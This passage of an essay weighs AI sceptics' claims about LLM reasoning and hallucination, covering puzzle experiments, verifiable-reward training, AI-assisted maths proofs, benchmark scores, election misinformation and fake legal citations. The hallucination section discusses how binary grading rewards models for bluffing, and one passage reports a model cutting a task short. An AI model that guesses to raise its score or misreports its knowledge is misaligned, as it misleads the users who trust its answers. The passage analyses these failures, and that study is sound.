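| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-27B (Google) | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

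Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed the models eight worked solutions to the same problem before giving them the altered version. This hardly helped the models that had done well on the ordinary problems. The researchers concluded that LLMs were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to replicate steps from their training data.

The table shows that the models are unreliable. A system that loses 30 points when problems include irrelevant details, such as the size of some kiwis, shouldn't be trusted with a tax return. The table is weaker evidence that the models weren't reasoning at all. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so subtracting the five small kiwis is a bad guess about what the questioner wanted, and Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't report how often schoolchildren make the same guess. The middle column also weakens their case, because longer problems lowered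 the score of every model in the table except o1-preview.

Irrelevant clauses still mislead some models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) repeats the experiment with clauses that a recent Claude model wrote, and they cut accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. Padding of similar length without digits made no measurable difference, so these models are misled by numbers that look as though they should be used, not by the extra length.

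### Towers and boats

In June 2025 another Apple team, with several of the same members, tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team used puzzles instead of school problems because it could make a puzzle harder in small steps and check every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

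Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times. Standard LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds solved almost none of the hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time and began to fail at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

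Newspapers covered the paper enthusiastically. Marcus wrote in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* that it had all but eviscerated the notion that LLMs can reason reliably.

Within days there was a rebuttal, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, as Lawsen cheerfully admits. It makes three objections worth taking seriously:

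- *Length.* Each move takes about ten tokens to write down. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. Small errors also add up. If a model gets each token right 99.99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it will write out a 10,000-token solution perfectly only 37 per cent of the time.
- *Impossible puzzles.* Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat at three seats while adding more pairs of passengers. With six or more pairs, the river puzzle has no solution, so they were marking models down for failing to do the impossible.
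- *Format.* When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials.

The second objection is right about the large river puzzles, but it doesn't explain the failures on the small ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only eleven moves. The first objection explains why models failed at fifteen disks, but not why they failed at eight, since the 255 moves needed for eight disks fit easily within the limit. Lawsen noticed this too, and suggested that the models were choosing to stop. One had written that it would end there "to avoid making this too long".

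*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the river puzzle using only cases that have a solution. Models then solved it with more than a hundred pairs, but they still stumbled on the tower at around eight disks. Both sides had a point, because the reasoning models of early 2025 could write programs that solved the tower but couldn't reliably carry out the solution by hand. It is therefore less surprising that supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the models could already produce it. Many people who understand long division would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 steps of it, and the usual response would be to suggest a calculator rather than conclude that they can't reason.

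### Training on answers that a program can check

The models in that experiment were early products of a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has done more than anything else to change the verdicts in this section. Shojaee and colleagues credit the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched OpenAI's o1, with showing openly how well it works. A typical version goes like this:

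1. Engineers take an LLM that has already trained on text. It can attempt a mathematics problem but often gets it wrong.
2. They collect problems whose solutions a program can check, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer.
3. The model writes perhaps sixteen attempts at one problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
4. The program gives a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. If four of the sixteen are right, the average is 0.25.
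5. A learning algorithm subtracts that average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. It then adjusts the model so that the tokens in the right attempts become a little more probable and those in the wrong attempts a little less.
6. The engineers repeat this over a great many problems and bring in harder ones as the model improves.

Only problems that the model sometimes solves are useful, because when it always or never solves a problem, every attempt scores exactly the average and contributes nothing.

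When training rewards right answers, nobody has to write down rules for good reasoning. Attempts that recheck a calculation, or drop a hopeless approach and start again, reach right answers more often than attempts that carry on regardless, so the model learns to do these things more often. Training only to imitate text doesn't favour right answers in this way, and it makes a model more likely to repeat mistakes that are common on the internet.

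Researchers disagree about whether the method creates new abilities or only makes rare successes frequent. Shojaee and colleagues gave standard models the same total number of tokens as reasoning models, spread over many attempts. The standard models found a right answer about as often on an older set of competition problems, but the reasoning models did better on newer and less familiar problems. The dispute may not matter much in practice. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is good enough if a program can identify the successful attempt, though it is useless if nobody can.

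The method has two weaknesses. First, a program that checks only the final answer will reward a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same criticism of mathematics benchmarks, which mostly mark only the answers. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a computer can check every line. Second, many kinds of work have no checker. No program can determine whether a legal brief is persuasive or a historical explanation is true.

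### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, a month after *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The problems are new every year and require full proofs. The models wrote theirs in ordinary mathematical prose, and human graders marked them.

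FrontierMath is harder. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced it in late 2024 with hundreds of original problems like those professional mathematicians work on. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* gives 31.3 per cent as the top FrontierMath score in early March 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

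Someone already knew the answers to all of those questions. Open problems are a better test of discovery, because there is no solution for a model to have memorised. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems whose answers a program can check. Only ten have known solutions, and those are included for calibration. Nine systems attempted the problems, usually once each, and three, all from OpenAI, found something new.

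In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that, for n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grew only very slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

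OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, counts 372 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and calls the day one of the biggest in mathematical history. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Moshkovitz complained that the paper was horribly written, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical construction unlike the ones people had been using.

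### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result came on 20 November 2026 and concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and primes become scarcer further along. Mathematicians have long had a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis sets a tight limit on the estimate's error. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis is formally about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane.

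Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof together with Claude. Alpöge chose the direction and guided the search for months. He started in a simpler mathematical setting and moved towards one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude did much of the work within this approach and made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

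Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean rather than a paper. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each theorem is an exact statement, and each step has to follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier theorems. A small core program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Plausible wording, which usually hides LLMs' mistakes, doesn't affect this check. Authors can also build on mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already proved in Lean.

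A Lean proof can still mislead. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other one? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

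Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes working through these points on servers at the University of Waterloo. He set out the formal theorems, explained why they correctly state the intended results, and scanned the source for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran every file through the kernel again, then checked the 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on with a second kernel, which other programmers had written independently. Neither kernel found an error. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a statement in which Lean's community announced its "full confidence" in the proof.

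The proof is therefore correct, but hardly anyone can say why it works. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has used models from three companies to write a 265-page guide for human readers, but thirteen of its steps still rely on the Lean code. A shorter version of the proof, at 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

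### Marcus's replies

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company hadn't disclosed the procedure, the training or the failure rate behind its results. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever".

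In November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautions against reading too much into it. An exceptionally talented mathematician steered the whole process, and Marcus thinks the AI could not have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean, symbolic AI of the kind he has long recommended, and on mathlib, more than two million lines written by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable to Lean or mathlib. Formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult almost everywhere else, and he says he predicted in 2024 that it would help mathematics most. He compares the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People said Deep Blue would change the world too, but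 it led to little outside chess.

He is right about the human guidance in the Riemann proof, and he would be right about some other results too. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. According to Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), everyone involved agrees that the solution built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

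The October results differ because most of them came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report that Torres summarises. People may have contributed to those proofs in other ways, but they didn't steer the model for months. Marcus's complaint about the failure rate still matters. If the model failed on thousands of other problems, that would be strong evidence that it is unreliable, though it would not undo the successes.

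The dependence on Lean is partly real, and Marcus deserves some credit for recommending that kind of partnership. But Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects steps. Neither it nor mathlib, which was already available to every mathematician, suggests that two ideas from different parts of number theory might fit together. Models also don't always need Lean. The Olympiad proofs were in prose, human readers checked the Erdős disproof, and Aaronson notes that only some of the 372 October results came with Lean certificates. Lean may have helped to train the models behind those results, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

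Marcus's point about verifiable domains holds up best. It follows almost directly from how models are trained, because they improve fast when a program can mark a million attempts overnight, but not when a person has to read each one. Nearly all the discoveries described so far are in mathematics or the mathematical side of computer science. The other field with the quickest progress is coding, where results are also easy to test.

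The obvious discovery outside mathematics is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, for which two of its makers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Raju finds it inexplicable that Bender and Hanna leave it out of their discussion of science. AlphaFold doesn't contradict Marcus's position, since it isn't an LLM and he considers it the kind of hybrid he favours.

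Burns (2025), in *The Silicon Illusion*, doubts that AlphaFold's 200 million predicted protein structures count as knowledge, because laboratories may need years to establish a single structure and a study of a protein family called serpins found that the predictions didn't match the measured shapes. The serpin result is a fair warning, but researchers can estimate how often the predictions are wrong by checking a sample. A long-running contest called CASP compares predictions with shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and AlphaFold 2 won it easily in 2020. Protein predictions can therefore be checked, as mathematics can, though the process is slow and somewhat expensive. Marcus's argument works better as a claim about how easily results can be checked than as a claim that mathematics is a special case.

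Deep Blue is his weakest comparison. It had special chips for searching chess positions and could do nothing else. Alpöge worked with Claude, a general model whose versions people also use to write code and summarise meetings. "Brute force" doesn't fit very well either, because Moshkovitz describes a construction that nobody in her field had thought of, and a search through chess moves doesn't produce new kinds of move. He may still be right to doubt that skill at proving theorems transfers to other work. It might not make a model better at diagnosing patients, for example, and a proof about prime numbers can't show whether it does.

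Two days after the proof's release, Marcus also wrote that nobody had yet drawn new techniques or concepts from it. The number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano were already discussing in *Scientific American* what its new ideas might lead to.

### Who moved the threshold?

Aaronson has lost patience with replies of this kind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written after the Navier–Stokes result and before the Riemann proof, he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems", seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI has now helped to solve two of them. Aaronson accuses the sceptics of playing a "neverending shell game", in which they respond to each achievement by saying that nobody ever denied AI could do it and asking to be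 told when it does the next thing. He says his own position is just the cautious one of 2006, updated for what has happened since.

He doesn't name anyone, and the charge doesn't apply equally to everyone. It's reasonable to replace a test that turned out to measure less than people thought, but not without admitting that the old claim failed. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved that guess wrong, so it made sense to stop using chess as the test.

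Marcus's record is mixed. His prediction about verifiable methods dates from 2024, before any of these results, so he didn't invent that exemption to escape them. But his statement that generative AI doesn't work for formal reasoning made no exemption for mathematics, which is among the most formal kinds of reasoning, and he didn't withdraw it in his posts of October and November 2026. Bender and Hanna never said what a machine would have to discover to change their minds, so they have no threshold to move. Aaronson's complaint therefore doesn't apply to them, but their view is also harder to learn anything from.

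### The verdicts

**"Cannot reason" is overtaken.** Reasoning here means getting from premises to a conclusion by valid steps, on a problem with no published solution. Models have now done this many times, and in the Riemann case two separate programs checked every step. A critic can still say that this isn't genuine reasoning because of what does or doesn't happen inside the model, but that claim can't be scored unless the critic adds what a model without genuine reasoning would be unable to do. Marcus's argument about extrapolation is similarly hard to score. A proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859 looks far from the training data, but a defender can always call it a recombination of known techniques, and the argument includes no way to measure how far is far enough.

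**"Does not reason reliably" is partly borne out.** It was true of the models Marcus could test in 2024, as the kiwi problem showed, and of the first reasoning models. On difficult mathematics problems with definite answers, the best models are now more reliable than nearly any person. The claim has held up better elsewhere. Some models still make mistakes when a problem includes an irrelevant number, and mathematicians wanted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis because an LLM's confident prose is not enough. A separate section covers false statements of fact, which Marcus treats as part of the same problem.

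**The claim that AI "cannot find anything new" is overtaken**, though it always came more from readers than from the books themselves. Bender and Hanna's forecast that AI is not likely to do all our scientific research is still open. So is their worry that it will narrow the questions scientists ask. The results so far do little to ease that worry, since they cluster in mathematics, the subject where results are easiest to check. Burns quotes a related warning by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett, who appeared on Bender and Hanna's podcast, that scientists will "produce more, but understand less". That was true of mathematics in the autumn of 2026. When Aaronson wrote about the October proofs, apparently no human yet understood more than a few of them, if any.

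Larson claims that nobody knows how to program abduction, the leap to an explanation. Checking a proof is deduction, but a person or model first has to guess which strange construction is worth trying, and a model made that guess for the Unique Games Conjecture. If such guesses count as abduction, Larson's claim is overtaken in mathematics. It is still open for cases like the murders in Poe's detective story, where no program can check whether the detective's explanation is right.

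## Hallucination

Researchers call it hallucination when a chatbot makes something up, and three of the eight books treat this as a basic fault of chatbots. Marcus thinks chatbots make false statements for the same reason they reason badly, because LLMs use statistics about text as a substitute for knowledge of the world, and the substitute sometimes fails. Talking with Hendrix (2024) about his book, in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, he said he had predicted such errors in 2001, and gave the example of a chatbot's false statement that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta.

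### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Marcus expects "new errors along similar lines" after every fix, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute falsehoods to the imitation of text, and Bender and Hanna call LLMs "text extruding machines". If an LLM produces true and false sentences by the same process, it has no faulty part to repair.

Readers can take three different claims from these passages:

1. LLMs will go on hallucinating.
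2. Nobody can remove hallucination from LLMs.
3. Hallucination makes LLMs unfit for serious use.

None of these follows from the one before. People misremember things, and no amount of training will stop them, but courts still hear witnesses.

Not all the authors hold the third claim. In December 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor titled a newsletter post "ChatGPT is a bullshit generator. But it can still be amazingly useful". Marcus comes closer to holding it. AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, from May 2025, reports his view that LLMs won't eliminate white-collar jobs, because in too many of them "getting the right answer actually matters". He accepts that LLMs are useful where occasional errors do little harm, such as in brainstorming and, more surprisingly, coding.

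AFP also reports Marcus's story that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered in 2023 to bet him "any amount of money that hallucinations would go away in three months". Marcus says he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman wouldn't take the bet, though Hoffman may remember the exchange differently. The forecast was wrong, whoever made it. Any three-month period starting in 2023 had ended by the end of March 2024, and chatbots were still inventing things. But one failed forecast is little evidence that the problem is permanent.

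### Why a model invents birthdays

The fullest explanation of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They asked the LLM DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Kalai and colleagues analyse the two stages of training separately. The first, learning to predict text, produces a base model. They prove that this model would write falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true.

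The proof compares writing with judging. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of false ones and wants to sort them. Any base model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. Statements above a certain probability count as true and the rest as false. The model will sort some of them wrongly, and the theorem links those mistakes to the falsehoods it writes:

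*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − two corrections*

One correction is the ratio of true answers to false ones, which is only 1 to 364 for a person's birthday. The other is how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance. Training pushes base models towards calibration, because if raising or lowering the probabilities overall would improve the predictions, training would already have done it.

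A model that has never read about a person can only guess whether a given date is their birthday, so it judges wrongly half the time. Its error rate when writing the birthday itself is therefore close to 100 per cent, as one would expect, since a random date is nearly always wrong.

The number of such gaps in a model can be estimated from the facts that appear only once in its training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. Alan Turing found that the share of one-offs in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new, so the next statement would have about a 20 per cent chance of concerning somebody new. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once in a wood can be fairly sure that it holds many more.

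The model can't reliably produce birthdays that weren't in its training text, but it has learned that sentences of this kind contain a date, so it supplies one. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem lowers this minimum slightly to allow for chance, to about 19 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples.

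Narayanan and Kapoor were right that imitating text leads to falsehoods, and there is now a proof. The theory is more specific than their version, because it predicts errors on obscure, patternless facts and few on famous ones. LLMs seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, so it would be too strong to say that they don't memorise facts.

Other errors occur because LLMs receive text as tokens such as "EEP", not as letters. This is why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. More reasoning can fix that kind of mistake, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

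### Exams with no marks for "I don't know"

The theorem applies only to base models, which hardly anyone uses directly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, has a title that sceptics like to quote, but its result covers only calibrated models. A finished chatbot can depart from calibration by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

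Nobody would pay much for that system. Kalai and colleagues also cite mathematical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Hallucination is therefore easy to remove if the model may say very little, but how much it can say without error remains an open question.

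The second stage of training ought to teach a model when not to answer, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests teach it to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only some.

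Their remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Take a required confidence of 75 per cent. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and ought to decline. At 90 per cent it should expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and ought to answer. At exactly 75 per cent it makes no difference.

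Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions, and both can reliably answer 50 of them. The first model declines to answer the other 50. The second guesses at them and gets 10 right, for a total of 60 right and 40 wrong.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 75% | 3 | 50 | −60 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | −300 |

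Under ordinary marking, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, the model that guesses when unsure scores higher than the one that admits it doesn't know, and its developer can report the higher score in a press release. Deducting more than a quarter of a point for each wrong answer reverses the ranking.

The argument shows what a model would do if it simply maximised its score, but not how much of real chatbots' bluffing comes from benchmarks. The remedy also works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, and there is some evidence that models can. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy until reinforcement learning weakened the match.

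### Scores on three tests

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 4,326 short questions that each have one undisputed answer. Its writers chose questions that had already tripped up at least one OpenAI model, so the error rates are far higher than in everyday use. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. OpenAI published these results for three of its own models:

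| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two small reasoning models answered about the same share of questions correctly, with the older one slightly ahead. But the newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers, because it declined to answer more than half the questions. This shows that developers can greatly reduce hallucination without making a model more knowledgeable, if they accept a product that often declines to answer.

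Hallucination rates haven't always fallen. PersonQA, an in-house OpenAI test, asks about public figures, again without web search. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o1 had hallucinated on 16 per cent of the questions, its successor o3 on 33 per cent and o4-mini on 48 per cent. OpenAI partly explained the increase by saying that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones. Marcus could fairly point out that the newer models reasoned better but made up more about people, which counts against the expectation that reasoning would cure hallucination.

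AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without the web. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one takes a point away and a refusal counts as zero, which is the 50 per cent rule in the earlier table. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 per cent, but it was wrong on only roughly 41 per cent of all the questions. It answered about 53 per cent correctly, more than its rivals of that month, and declined only about 6 per cent.

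Most people now use chatbots that can look things up. Marcus told Hendrix in September 2024 that the systems "can't actually fact check" and can't do a web search to find out whether he owns a chicken. That was already too strong, since Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been searching the web since February 2023, and it is false of later products. But Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not fully solve the problem, because a model is still rewarded for guessing when it finds nothing useful. Commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

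### Asking chatbots how to vote

The US midterm elections of November 2026 let researchers test chatbots on questions that matter to users. On Election Day, more than 5 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest test, which its founder summarises in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. They covered 63 close races and had collected 151,872 answers by late October, along with more than 1.5 million citations, so these were mostly systems that cite sources.

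In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9 per cent contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The chatbots refused, returned an error message or gave no answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

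Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report in which Anthropic objected to the result for Claude. Anthropic told NPR that researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar, but that comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it applies only to Claude, and Copilot's rate was nearly as bad. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

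In the *Washington Post*'s *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't happening, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots had often taken their mistakes from websites, many of which seemed to have used AI to write their pages.

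A chatbot that repeats errors from a web page has a different fault from one that invents a birthday, though the voter is misinformed either way. Better calibration wouldn't help much with the first fault, because the model has what looks like good evidence. If the page was written by AI, the chatbot may be repeating another model's invention, which wasn't a concern in 2022.

### Invented court cases

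Lawyers have provided the best-known examples of hallucination since 2023, when a judge in Manhattan fined two of them $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, assumed at the time that the story would deter other lawyers, but he now admits that this was naive (Willison, 2025).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held 116 cases in late May 2025, by Willison's count. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives an estimated total of 712 for the end of that December. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker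 reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases the same month.

These numbers don't prove that hallucination is getting worse, because they count cases and don't measure a rate. A case enters the database only if somebody uses AI for a filing, the AI invents something, the person misses it, and a court notices and writes about it. Suppose lawyers and litigants make 10,000 filings with AI in one year, and 2 per cent, or 200, contain an invented case that reaches a judge. If they make 100,000 the next year and the rate drops to 0.5 per cent, the count rises to 500 even though the rate has fallen by three quarters.

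AI use has grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for. But the database leaves out every fake citation that nobody noticed, so it can't show that the rate is falling either.

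In Vaquill's breakdown of the US entries, most (885) involve people without a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026. At that pace 2026 would end at around 465, a little over double the 2025 figure, after a fifteenfold rise in 2025. In most of the lawyers' cases the record doesn't identify the tool, so it is impossible to tell how many of the fabrications came from current frontier models rather than old or free ones. Some came from products sold specifically to lawyers.

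A fake citation is also among the easiest errors to catch. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, runs a free service that checks citations against more than 18 million real ones. Hicks thinks other mistakes are harder to see. In recent tests, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside, although the cases were real and the writing was fine. If models stop inventing cases but keep making such errors, the database will shrink and lawyers may become less careful than they should be.

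### How the three claims have fared

The sceptics predicted that LLMs would go on hallucinating, and after more than three years they still do, despite the arrival of reasoning models and the spread of web search. This is the sceptics' clearest success so far. Marcus deserves particular credit because he offered to bet money on this prediction when people in the industry were promising a quick fix.

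The claim that nobody can remove hallucination is unresolved. It is nearly proved for base models. For finished chatbots, it is true only if they have to answer almost every question, and GPT-5-thinking-mini shows how far the error rate drops when a chatbot can decline to answer. Nobody has yet built an LLM that answers a wide range of questions and never invents anything, so Marcus's 2024 remark that "nobody actually has a solution" still holds. His forecast that the technology will always be unpredictable is a much stronger claim.

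"Unfit for serious use" is overtaken as a general claim. Mathematicians have used LLMs to settle famous problems, with software to check the proofs, and most legal professionals now use general AI tools at work. Marcus's milder claim to Hendrix, that "you need a human in the loop" because the output isn't reliable, is partly borne out. How much the unreliability matters depends on how much work it takes to check the output. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few seconds, so a tool that sometimes invents cases can still save hours. A voter checking a registration deadline has to find the election office's own page, which they could have done without the tool.

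## Scaling and its limits

In the early 2020s, many people in the AI industry thought bigger models would fix bad reasoning and false statements. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), Marcus argued that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument". Researchers measured the benefits of scale by how well a model predicted words, and he doubted that this amounted to comprehension. He also doubted that the trend would last, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning".

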